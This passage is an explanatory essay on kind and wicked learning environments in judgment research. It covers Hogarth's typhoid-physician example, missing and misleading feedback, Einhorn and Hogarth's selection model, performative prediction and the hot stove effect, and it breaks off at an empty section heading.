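# Kind and wicked learning environments: when experience trains good intuition and when it misleads

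## What makes a learning environment kind or wicked

In the psychology of judgment, a learning environment is the conditions under which people make judgments and may or may not find out how they turned out. The psychologist Robin Hogarth divided these environments into kind and wicked. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate, timely and plentiful, so practice can train sound intuition. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or systematically misleading, and practice can train false beliefs that feel as certain as true ones. The distinction is relevant to deciding when to trust an experienced person's hunch.

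Hogarth introduced the idea of wickedness with a story that the medical author Lewis Thomas told about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. The physician was known for diagnosing typhoid fever early. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his forecasts. The forecasts always came true because his hands were spreading the infection, so each new patient added to an apparently perfect record. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, quote Thomas's verdict that he was "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the New York cook who infected others without falling ill herself. Thomas published the story in 1983, long after the events, so it illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence of how often such errors happen.

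### How feedback shapes intuition

*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) defines intuitive responses as those people reach "with little apparent effort, and typically without conscious awareness". Hogarth divides thinking between a deliberate system, which takes effort and draws on limited attention, and a tacit system, which runs automatically and produces intuitions. A few tacit responses are inborn, but he thinks that many, and perhaps most, are learned.

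Some of that learning starts out deliberate. *Educar la intuición* (Hogarth, 2003), an essay for general readers, describes an eleven-month-old boy who is walking across a room when he hears his mother say his name. He falls over because walking takes all his attention. A few years later he will be able to walk and talk at once. Other learning is never deliberate. Most people can say roughly how often they went to the cinema in the past six months, although they never tried to keep count.

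People learn which things go together in their experience without asking whether that experience was a fair sample. This is efficient, but it can mislead them. Children do not intuit that the world is round, because everything they have seen of it looks flat, and Hogarth counts this as a wicked environment. Manners learned at home feel natural but can be inappropriate abroad. Confidence also tends to grow with the amount of experience, whatever its quality, so two professionals with twenty years of experience can feel equally sure of their hunches even when only one has had useful feedback.

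Hogarth defines kind and wicked learning environments by the feedback people get on their judgments. In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, as Hogarth and colleagues restate it, an environment is wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or absent, and kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and links outcomes directly to the appropriate judgments. His 2002 wording adds that feedback in a kind environment must also be fast, and that people in a wicked one can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. The 2015 paper instead bases the distinction on whether the cases a person learned from match the cases to which they apply the lesson. Kindness is a matter of degree, and Hogarth and colleagues call it a necessary condition for accurate intuition, though other conditions may also be needed.

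### Missing, late and misleading feedback

When a driver turns the steering wheel, the car changes direction at once, so the driver learns exactly what the movement did. Feedback can fall short of this in three ways.

Feedback can be missing because choosing one action often hides the results of the others. For example, an interviewer who feels uneasy about a candidate who looks excellent on paper, and turns them down, will probably never learn how they would have done in the job. Hogarth also notes that people who act on a false expectation usually get some signal that it was false, but people who overlook a real connection get none.

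Late feedback is a common problem in lending. A loan officer may wait a long time to see whether a borrower repays, and meanwhile keeps approving other loans on the same instinct. By the time the borrower defaults, the officer may have forgotten what made the application look good.

The typhoid physician received misleading feedback, and Hogarth gives an everyday example of the same problem. You smile at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and you conclude that this person likes you. If you had kept a straight face, the acquaintance might have done the same, and you might have concluded the opposite. Your own behaviour produced part of the evidence. Misleading feedback harms confidence more than the other two defects do, because it makes a belief seem confirmed, while a lack of feedback only leaves it untested. The defects can also combine. Granting or refusing a loan can itself affect how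 the applicant fares, so the loan officer's feedback may be both late and distorted.

Hogarth tried to measure how much feedback people get in ordinary working life. In a study he reports in *Educar la intuición*, 24 executives from five countries, aged 30 to 45, received text messages at random moments, four or five times a day, over four to ten working days. At each message they described their latest decision and answered questions about feedback on it. They had received or expected feedback on about 65% of their decisions. About 35% of the feedback took at least a week to arrive, and much of it was uninformative. Two decades later, *Reflections on judgmental ability* (Hogarth, 2023) reported that managers and undergraduates in a study using the same method had received or expected feedback on 60% of their decisions. The executives were a convenience sample, and Hogarth said it was hard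 to know whether they were typical. The figures also cover only feedback that people noticed. If they are roughly right, people whose job is largely to make decisions are aware of no feedback on more than a third of them.

### Difficulty, randomness and "wicked problems"

A hard task can be kind, even if many people do it badly. According to research reviewed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), chess masters need about a decade of serious play to learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. But chess is kind because opponents look for mistakes to exploit, so a bad move usually has consequences within the game. The typhoid physician's task was wicked even though it was easy, since he only had to touch a tongue and wait. The severity of mistakes doesn't determine whether a task is kind either. A tightrope walker can be badly hurt by an error but still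 gets accurate feedback.

Good feedback can make up for a lack of skill. Hogarth illustrates this with a target whose width is a tenth of its distance from you. If you fire once in a random direction within the half-circle in front of you, your chance of hitting the target is the angle it fills divided by 180 degrees, or about 3.2%. If you can instead walk towards the target and check your direction now and then, you will almost certainly reach it, even if you can hardly aim. Hogarth concludes that getting feedback and reading it properly often matter more than predictive ability. The example assumes that each check shows the target's true position, an assumption that fails in a wicked environment.

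Randomness is also different from wickedness, although learners can find the two hard to tell apart. For example, a personnel manager may hire using a test that predicts job performance imperfectly, so that some high scorers disappoint and some middling scorers do well. Hogarth and colleagues class this as a kind environment because the errors are random and fall on both sides, so the true relation becomes clear over enough cases. They concede that people in a very noisy kind environment can predict worse than people in some wicked ones. But more experience averages out random errors, whereas it leaves a systematic distortion in place and makes the learner more confident in it, which is why seeing more patients would not have helped the typhoid physician.

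The third confusion comes from the word "wicked" itself. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, gave the name "wicked problems" to public policy questions, such as where to run a motorway or what to do about poverty, that have no definitive formulation and no point at which the work is finished. Solutions to these problems can be better or worse, but nobody can show them to be true or false. Their term describes a kind of problem, while Hogarth's describes the conditions under which a person learns and applies even to questions with definite answers, such as whether a patient has typhoid. Rittel and Webber held that wicked problems allow no final test of a solution and little room for trial and error, so a planner who works on them will usually be learning in a wicked environment too. But many wicked learning environments involve small, well-defined,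 repeated tasks.

### Predictability and the chance to learn

Even if a kind environment is necessary for good intuition, it may not be sufficient. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had built his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied professionals for whom it worked. They had expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment must be predictable enough to contain regularities, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn them. How certain the person feels counts for little, since in their view subjective experience is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

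Klein's research on firefighters describes a kind environment. He and his co-workers found that commanders of firefighting crews rarely compared options. They usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and adjusted it if they saw a flaw. They could do this because fires follow regular patterns, and more than a decade of real and simulated fires had taught them how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses.

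In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army from field tests and an interview. He felt he knew each candidate and could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school then showed that the assessments had negligible validity, meaning they could barely separate good candidates from bad. Yet he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He had received accurate feedback, but what he saw in the tests and interviews had almost no connection with how candidates later did, so he had almost no pattern from which to learn a reliable intuition.

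Poor intuition can therefore come from a lack of reliable signs or a lack of good feedback. Typhoid has signs that a doctor can learn, but the physician's own hands spread the disease, which kept him from learning them. A stock picker gets exact prices every day, but, as the online chapter *Expertise* explains, if a price already reflects what the public knows, then public information gives little clue to where it will go next. Better feedback could have corrected the physician's intuition, but at most it can show the stock picker that there is little to learn.

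The two conditions may not be independent. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable. On that view, the stock picker's feedback is inaccurate, because a gain or a loss is such weak evidence of whether the reasoning behind the trade was sound. A share price reports the outcome accurately, but it is almost useless for learning which cues to trust. Keeping the conditions separate still seems more useful, because it helps someone with a bad record decide whether to look for better feedback or stop relying on hunches in that field.

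### The popular version

The journalist David Epstein brought Hogarth's terms to a much wider public in *Range* (2019), which argues for breadth over early specialisation. Epstein describes kind environments as those where patterns repeat and feedback is extremely accurate and usually fast. In wicked ones, the rules are often unclear or incomplete, patterns may not repeat, and feedback is often delayed, inaccurate or both. He added in an interview with the education magazine Tes that the rules may change. WGBH's *the advantage of being a generalist* (2019), a write-up of Epstein's argument, attributes to Hogarth himself a list of criteria that starts with clear rules, clear goals and repetitive patterns, and includes feedback only after these.

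The definition now includes stability as well as feedback. The change probably comes from the way Epstein uses Kahneman and Klein. He calls the fields that Klein studied kind and those that interested Kahneman wicked, which adds their condition of predictability to Hogarth's term. He has some grounds for this, since he credits Hogarth with the remark that much of the world is "Martian tennis", a game whose rules nobody has explained and which may change without notice. Instability also damages expertise. *Range* cites a study in which experienced accountants did worse than novices when a new tax law replaced the one they knew.

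The two criteria can give opposite answers. Typhoid followed the same rules from one patient to the next, and the physician repeated the same routine with the same result every time. Judged by stable rules and repeating patterns, his hospital was a very kind environment, yet it is Hogarth's model of a wicked one. Judging by stability alone can also make a kind environment look wicked. Hogarth and colleagues note that a changing environment can be kind if people can infer the pattern of change from experience, as they do with the seasons. Weather forecasters work with conditions that shift daily, but they find out promptly whether they were right.

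The right response to a wicked environment also depends on the criterion used to define it. According to the blog Commoncog, Epstein implies that kind environments reward specialisation, and that because tennis is less kind than golf, Roger Federer was free to try other sports at an age when Tiger Woods was already specialising. Gaining broader experience may be good career advice where the rules keep changing, but it does little for someone whose feedback is distorted. A second specialty would not have shown the typhoid physician that his hands were spreading the disease. He needed to see what happened to patients whose tongues he had never touched.

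## Models of feedback distorted by selection and by the judge's own actions

In 1978, more than twenty years before Hogarth wrote about wicked learning environments, he and the psychologist Hillel Einhorn published a model of how people come to trust their own poor judgment. Research had found poor judgment in many people and situations, and in some clinical settings predictions had no validity at all, yet people remained confident in their own judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth argued that experience can itself produce this confidence, even in people who pay attention to how their decisions turn out.

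### Success without skill

The model describes someone who accepts or rejects cases, such as a manager choosing among job applicants. The manager forms an overall impression of each applicant, which the model treats as a score, and hires everyone who scores above a cutoff. Each hire then turns out well or badly, which makes the manager more or less confident.

To find out whether the scores separate good applicants from bad ones, the manager needs to know how often hires succeed and how often rejected applicants would have succeeded. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), a review chapter that summarises the model, points out that managers cannot normally observe the second figure. They see only the first, the hit rate, which can be high for reasons unrelated to skill.

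The base rate is one such reason. If 80% of applicants would do well in the job, a manager who hires at random will see about 80% of hires do well. Another is the selection ratio, the share of applicants the manager accepts. In a simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, half of all cases are good, the scores of good and bad cases each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and good cases score one point higher on average. Under these assumptions, a judge who accepts the top-scoring half has a hit rate of about 69%. If the same judge accepts only the top 19%, the hit rate rises to about 82%, although the judge is no better at telling good cases from bad. Finally, acceptance can have a treatment effect, as when a new employee does well because of the training that came with the job.

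A manager's hit rate, the share of hires who succeed, leaves out how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 50 of them would succeed in it. Manager A hires 20, of whom 14 succeed. Of the 80 people A turns away, 36 would have succeeded. A has some skill, since 70% of the people A hired succeed and only 45% of the rest would have, but A sees only the 70%.

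The four quantities are connected by a simple equation. If b is the base rate, s the selection ratio, h the hit rate and m the success rate that the rejected applicants would have had, then

b = sh + (1 − s)m.

A knows that s is 0.2 and h is 0.7, but that leaves two unknowns. If none of the rejected applicants would have succeeded, the base rate is 14%, and if all of them would have, it is 94%. At a base rate of 70%, A would have done no better than a lottery, and at anything higher A would have done worse. A's records are the same in every case. A made six bad hires and turned away 36 good applicants, but will find out only about the bad hires. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of the Graduate Record Examination for graduate school admission, similarly argues that tests should be judged by their misclassification rates, because their usefulness depends on base rates and admission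 quotas as well as on validity.

Manager B picks 20 of the same 100 applicants at random. Ten of them would have succeeded unaided, but B gives every hire a good mentor, and 16 succeed. B therefore sees a hit rate of 80% and looks like a better judge of people than A, despite having no skill at selecting them.

B would still be mistaken after learning the missing outcomes. Suppose B traces the 80 rejected applicants and finds that half of them succeeded in similar jobs elsewhere, without mentors. B would then compare 80% success among the hires with 50% among the rejected applicants, a wider gap than A's, and take it as proof of skill at choosing applicants. But B needs to know how the hires would have done without mentoring, or how the rejected applicants would have done with it. Selection and treatment effects are separate problems, so correcting for one can leave the other in place.

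Occasionally an accident reveals how rejected cases turn out. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) opens with an example from 1979, when the state legislature ordered the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to find places for 50 extra applicants. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of the impressions they made in unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like. Dana, Dawes and Peterson note that organisations everywhere use such interviews despite a vast literature suggesting that they have little validity. They conclude from how the students had turned out by the end of their training that the expense of interviewing every applicant had apparently been wasted. Without the legislature's order, the interviewers would have seen only the students they had chosen, most of whom would presumably have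 become doctors.

### How confidence and the cutoff change

The way people remember outcomes adds to the problem. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which the psychologist William Estes found that people stored outcomes as frequencies rather than probabilities. A manager might likewise remember 14 successful hires but not whether there were 20 hires or 50. To turn a count into a probability, people must also keep track of the times the event did not happen, which takes attention and memory.

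Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined validity, base rates, selection ratios and treatment effects. They found a wide range of conditions under which ordinary outcome feedback is enough for people to learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment. The model can't show how common these conditions are, because that depends on the base rates and treatment effects in actual jobs.

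Selective feedback can also change the cutoff. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, the judge moves the cutoff a little after each decision that seems to have been wrong. With full feedback, both kinds of mistake move the cutoff, and a judge who starts out far too lenient ends up near the best one. With selective feedback, the judge has to assume something about the rejected cases. A judge who assumes that every rejection was correct notices only bad acceptances, each of which raises the cutoff, so the judge becomes steadily stricter and accepts too few cases. A judge who assumes that every rejection was a mistake ends up too lenient.

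The stricter judge will find the problem especially hard to notice, because a higher cutoff raises the visible hit rate while turning away more good applicants. The simulation weights both kinds of mistake equally, but some of this strictness would be sensible where a bad acceptance does far more harm than a missed opportunity.

### The waiter's experiment

Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate treatment effects with a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously. He gives those customers better service. If good service brings larger tips, the people he picked will tip more than the others, whether or not he can predict who will tip well.

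The waiter could test his predictions by giving poor service to some customers he expects to be generous and good service to some he expects to be mean. If tips follow the service and not his predictions, he has no special insight. Until he does this, he sees only two of the four combinations of prediction and service, so he can't tell whether tips reflect his insight or his service.

The experiment could cost the waiter money. If his predictions are worthless, swapping the service at equal numbers of tables should not change his total tips, because the customers who gain from the swap will tip as much as the others would have. If his predictions are right, he loses money, because the customers he neglects would have tipped more for good service. He therefore has to risk some income now to find out whether he has been misdirecting his effort. That risk is more worthwhile for someone who will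 wait tables for years than for someone who leaves next week. Einhorn and Hogarth say this dilemma is quite frequent, and they doubt that people who understood it would necessarily choose to learn.

They also draw on work by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who compared ways of learning how one thing depends on another, from true experiments to unaided intuition. Hammond concluded that the most powerful methods are the least feasible, so people mostly rely on the weakest. A manager who hires a few low scorers on purpose has to explain this to colleagues, and a doctor may have no acceptable way to withhold a treatment.

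Einhorn called situations like the waiter's "outcome-irrelevant learning structures". In these tasks, good outcomes do nothing to correct poor judgment, or even make it worse, because the person does not know how the task works or is seriously wrong about it. Whether a task fits the definition therefore depends partly on what the person understands. The restaurant fits it for a waiter who thinks that tips depend only on the customer, but a colleague who knows that service matters, and varies it, can learn from the same tips.

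Einhorn and Hogarth compare this to what the behaviourist B. F. Skinner called superstition. Skinner fed pigeons at fixed intervals regardless of what they did, and many kept repeating what they happened to be doing when the food arrived. With people, it is harder to say what a reward reinforces. A shopper might buy only products that pass every test on a mental checklist. If she likes what she buys, she may become more attached to those products, to the checklist, or to both. She may not be aware of the checklist, and she will never try the products that failed one test but would have pleased her. In *Learning from experience and suboptimal rules in decision making*, Einhorn (1982) studied such rules and asked when people fail to learn about the mistakes their rules produce.

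### Six relations between learning and use

The 1978 model covers people who select and then act. In 2015, Hogarth and colleagues placed it in a broader classification that compares the learning setting, where a person gains experience, with the target setting, where they use that experience. The paper distinguishes six cases and illustrates each with a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among applicants.

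| Case | How the settings compare | Hiring illustration | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| B | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| C | The learning setting lacks part of the target setting | The manager never hired anyone with a low score, so has no record of how low scorers perform | Wicked |
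| D | The target setting lacks part of the learning setting | The local university lowers its standards and high scorers stop applying, but the manager doesn't notice | Wicked |
| E | They overlap only partly, for systematic reasons | Everyone the manager hired had special help, such as an excellent mentor | Wicked |
| F | They have nothing in common | The manager judges applicants by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance | Wicked |

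Manager A's missing applicants are an example of case C, as is survivorship bias, where failures disappear before anyone can learn from them. Manager B's mentoring is an example of case E.

Cases D and F fit the wicked category less well. In case D, the manager has experience with the full range of people who now apply, and with others who no longer do. If test scores still predict performance as they used to, the manager can interpret each new score correctly and will only misjudge the group, for instance by expecting the usual number of stars. That is a milder problem than never having seen a low scorer perform. In case F, the manager's problem is a useless cue. With a full record of how good-looking and plain employees performed, the manager could discover that looks don't matter, so the feedback may be perfectly good. This case is more like Kahneman's army interviews than the other wicked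 cases.

The classification does explain why more experience helps in case B but not in cases C or E. Suppose Manager A uses the success rate among hires to estimate how many of all applicants would succeed. The true figure is 50%, but A's estimate is 70%. With 20 hires, the margin of error from chance alone is about 20 percentage points either way, so a careful manager would admit that the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With 2,000 hires chosen in the same way, the margin shrinks to about two points, and A would be almost sure that the figure lay between 68% and 72%, a range that excludes the correct answer.

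People seldom notice the distortion because they tend to assume that the two settings match. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, blame many errors of inference on this assumption and add that acting on false beliefs can reinforce them. The assumption can still be reasonable, because it takes little effort and people often need to know only which of two options is better, not by how much.

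### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning researchers have since given case E a mathematical form. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes default more likely. When the bank next updates its model, a default will count as evidence that similar applicants are bad risks.

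Ordinary statistical learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever the predictor does with them. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with a function they call the distribution map. If θ stands for the settings of a predictor, then D(θ) is the pattern of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on that predictor's output. This allows two definitions of a good predictor:

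- A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower average error on the data that the first one produced.
- A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower average error when each is scored on the data that it would itself produce.

The bank can check for stability using its own records, because it only has to test whether another model would have predicted the outcomes of the same loans better. To check for optimality, it would have to know how borrowers would have behaved if it had used another model and charged them different rates. The waiter lacks this kind of information too.

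Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. As an invented example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecaster predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises that chance by a quarter of a point. The forecaster first predicts 70%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The forecaster then predicts 75%, and the event happens 76.25% of the time. The predictions settle at about 76.7%, where they match the results. The forecaster is then stable and perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of about 0.179.

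A forecaster who predicted 90% would do better. The event would then happen 80% of the time, so the forecaster would be overconfident, but the average squared error would fall to 0.170 because the outcomes would be more predictable. The stable forecaster can't see this, because in their own records the event happens 76.7% of the time, and on those records a prediction of 90% has an error of about 0.197 and looks worse. In the general version of the example, the cue shifts the chance of the event by μ and the prediction has an influence of strength ε. The stable prediction is then μ/(1 − ε) away from 50% and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) away, so the two agree only if the prediction has no influence.

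The difference in error is small here, but it can be very large. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies predictions that influence the events they predict. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that falsify it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still be calibrated. Perdomo shows that algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently, but also constructs a case in which the forecasts are nearly useless.

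In that case, a yes-or-no event happens with a probability one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the prediction is higher, so no single prediction can be exactly right. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% will pass almost any test of calibration, while being unable to tell whether the next event will happen. This forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible for this problem. A forecaster who always predicted 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

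A forecaster who always predicted 100% would also have an error of 0.01, because the event would then almost always happen. If the event is a heart attack, the two forecasts are equally accurate, but one makes the heart attack almost certain. "Optimal" here refers only to predictive accuracy. By that standard, the typhoid physician, whose forecasts always came true, was performatively optimal as well as stable. Perdomo notes that designers can choose a goal that rewards good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, likewise distinguishes predicting accurately from predicting to influence events, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it.

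Organisations often retrain their models when the data change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a two-step cycle in which someone optimises a model and its use then shifts the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the cycle settles at a stable point if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, every stable point lies close to the optimum, so retraining is reasonable when predictions only weakly influence the data. These conditions fail in some common situations. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success falls below a threshold, a tiny change in a prediction can determine whether a student gets help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which methods that search for a stable point end up at the predictor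 with the greatest error.

According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), finding the optimum requires much stricter conditions than finding a stable point. One method it describes first learns the distribution map, then uses it to find the best predictor. Learning the map requires finding out what happens under predictions other than the current one. The bank would have to offer a low rate to some applicants who seem risky, and it would face the waiter's dilemma with larger sums at stake.

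### Diagnosing a wicked environment in advance

The two-settings framework defines wickedness by comparing the learning setting with the target setting. But people usually rely on experience because they don't yet know what the target setting is like. If they can only discover a mismatch when a prediction fails, calling an environment wicked only explains errors after they happen.

This objection is only partly right, because some mismatches follow from how the records came about. Manager A can know that rejected applicants' outcomes are missing without knowing anything else about them. Manager B can notice that only hires get mentors. A person can therefore detect cases C and E by asking whose outcomes they will never see and whether their own decision affects the result. The answers show that a distortion is possible but not how large it is. For example, A's hit rate was compatible with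 great skill, no skill, or judgment worse than chance.

Case D is harder to foresee. The manager can't learn from old files that the university has lowered its standards, and the hiring procedure hasn't changed. Someone who monitors the applicant pool might notice the change early, but no one can list every change worth watching for, so the objection holds for this kind of mismatch.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* offers a broader warning sign, stating that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. This is too broad to be of much use, because a forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing, and many that people do read have little effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) deals with another approach, which is to detect shifts that a model's own predictions cause in a stream of data. Such tests could reveal an influence that nobody suspected,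 but only after it has begun.

The same records can be kind for one question and wicked for another. Manager A's 70% is a good forecast of how next year's hires will do if neither the applicants nor the cutoff changes. But it is a poor guide to whether A should lower the cutoff, and it doesn't show whether the interviews are worth their cost. B's 80% is likewise a fair estimate for people with mentors. Hogarth and colleagues come close to this point when they say that an inference depends on the group of cases a manager has in mind. So we can't call a job such as hiring or lending wicked without saying what the person is trying to learn from it. A manager who only asks how the next batch of hires will perform may get accurate answers for a whole career while turning away good people every year.

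### Accuracy without a kind environment

In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues claim that kind environments are necessary for accurate inferences, which is too strong. In the main text, they claim only that kind environments are necessary for accurate intuitive judgments.

Suppose Manager A learns from an outside source, such as a firm that once hired every applicant, that the base rate is 50%. A can then use the equation to calculate that the rejected applicants would have had a success rate of (0.5 − 0.14)/0.8, or 45%. A's records are still incomplete, but the inference is now correct. B could make a similar correction with a reliable estimate of how much mentoring helps. So a learner can reach an accurate conclusion in a wicked environment by correcting for the distortion.

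Knowing about the selection is not enough to correct for it. A knew from the start that the rejected applicants were missing, but needed the base rate, or some assumption in its place, to work out what they would have done. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how people ought to correct for missing observations. They also note that simple rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information can succeed even when the learning and target settings partly differ, provided the rules rely only on what the two settings have in common.

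Psychologists disagree about how well people manage without such help. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) holds that people cannot understand and control for the limits of their samples. The experiments in *Constructivist Coding*, however, found that selective feedback did not impair performance, because people used their general knowledge of the task to fill in what they had not seen. This fits Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, where the result depended on what the judge assumed about rejected cases. People can do well if their assumptions happen to be about right, but their feedback would not reveal wrong assumptions.

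*Rational Learning and Information Sampling* proves that judgments can be systematically biased even when people process their information perfectly and know how their sample arose. This can happen when they look for information to get good results and not simply to learn. In the hot stove effect, for example, a bad first experience ends the search, so people never get the information that further experience would have given them.

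The narrower claim, about intuition, is more plausible. As Hogarth describes it, intuition forms as if experience were a fair sample. Correcting for selection requires questioning that assumption and then doing deliberate arithmetic. Manager A can calculate that 45% of the rejected applicants would have succeeded and still feel, when meeting the next applicant, the confidence that comes from 14 good hires out of 20.

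## Models of learners who avoid failures or see only survivors

People also distort their own experience by giving up. Someone who has a bad first meal at a restaurant may never go back, and so never learn whether it was an off night. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Jerker Denrell and James March (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argued that people can become cautious and resistant to change just by repeating what worked and dropping what didn't, whereas other researchers often attribute this behaviour to traits such as a dislike of risk.

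### The hot stove effect in three rounds

In an invented game, a risky option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance each round, so its true average is zero. The learner judges the option by its average payoff so far and quits for good once that average falls below zero. Three rounds have eight equally likely payoff sequences, so the example uses eight learners, one for each sequence.

| Payoffs | Learners | What happens | Impression after three rounds |
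|---|---|---|---|
| −1 in the first round | 4 | Quit after round 1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 1 | Quits after round 3 | −1/3 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 1 | Still playing | +1/3 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1 | Still playing | +1/3 |
| +1, +1, +1 | 1 | Still playing | +1 |

Five of the eight have quit with an impression worse than the truth, and the average impression is −1/3. The error comes from their unequal chances to correct a first impression, since all eight remember their payoffs and do the arithmetic correctly. The four who started with a win kept playing, and later losses lowered the inflated impressions of three of them. The four who started with a loss saw no more payoffs, so they still think the option pays −1.

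More rounds make this worse. By round 99 about 92% of learners will have quit. Eventually all of them will, with an average final impression of about −0.57. If the alternative is a safe option that always pays zero, nobody forms a false impression of it. An observer who saw most learners choose the safe option over an equally good risky one would probably call them risk-averse.

Cutting back after bad results, without quitting altogether, also produces the error. A firm disappointed by recruits from one university may still hire a few of its graduates when it can't fill its places from elsewhere. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people's estimates are too low on average whenever they take a larger sample after a good start than after a bad one. In one of his examples, payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation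 of 1. Each learner takes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learners' final impressions average −0.14, and about 59% of them are negative.

This happens because the first two payoffs keep more weight when fewer payoffs follow them. If they average +1, ten more payoffs will on average pull the impression down to 1/6. If they average −1, a single extra payoff will on average raise it only to −2/3. The error also grows with the variability of the payoffs, so it is largest for risky options. With a standard deviation of 5, the average impression is −0.705. People who sample more after a bad start make the opposite error, so a firm that gives extra trial orders only to suppliers who began badly will tend to overrate its suppliers.

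Denrell then asks whether ideal reasoning would remove the problem. He considers learners who follow Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, and who therefore trust small samples less. The learners know that the options' true values vary around zero. Their beliefs are right on average, yet 53% of them end up believing that their option is worth less than zero, or 58% when the payoffs are noisier. The optimists are fewer but have larger samples and hold more extreme beliefs, so the two groups balance each other in the average. Each learner has the best belief that the evidence allows, so it would be odd to call any learner's reasoning mistaken.

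### When the effect shrinks

*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes two assumptions behind the effect: that people learn about an option only by choosing it, and that they choose according to how good they expect it to be.

The first assumption fails when people can see the outcomes of options they didn't take. If the quitters in the game could watch the later rounds, all eight learners would see three payoffs and their impressions would average zero. An investor who sells a share can still look up its price, but an employer rarely hears how a rejected applicant did elsewhere.

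The second fails when something other than a good impression keeps people in contact with an option. You may dislike a colleague at first, but if you share an office you will get plenty of further evidence. A learner can also commit to a number of trials in advance. Someone who plays all three rounds before judging is as likely to end up too optimistic as too pessimistic. Committing in advance is easy with free samples and much harder when a trial means hiring someone or moving to another city.

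Other people's experience can also help, depending on what they share. By the time they quit or finished round three, the eight learners had seen 16 payoffs between them, eight wins and eight losses. Pooling these records gives the right answer, but averaging only the learners' impressions gives −1/3. In *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, Park and Puranam used computer models to show that learning from others can make up for known limits of learning by doing, even when the others know no more than the learner.

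Sharing experiences can also spread the error. Denrell gives the example of online reviews. Shoppers avoid products with poor ratings and so write few new reviews of them, which lets a bad rating last longer than a good one. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this kind of process a collective hot stove effect. A shopper who reads a hundred reviews may therefore be relying on a few early customers who were unlucky.

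### Why a good learner may accept the error

Like the waiter's experiment, correcting a false impression can lose more than it gains. Suppose a new option is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one yields +1 in 60% of rounds and −1 in the rest, and a bad one has those odds reversed. The alternative always yields zero. The learner tries the new option once and gets −1.

The chance that the option is good has now dropped to 40%, so another try would lose 0.04 on average. It might also reveal that the option is good, but that helps only if there is time to profit from it. Working backwards from the last round shows that the learner should try again only if at least six rounds remain. With fewer left, quitting is the right choice even though the option still has a 40% chance of being good.

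Some early exits are still mistakes. If the option is good, a learner who follows the crude rule from the first game, quitting whenever the running average drops below zero, will eventually abandon it two times in three. Over a long game, that loses 0.2 a round. Quitting early can also harm other people, which the learner has no reason to consider, because an option that everyone drops early produces no evidence for those who come later.

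### Failures that disappear

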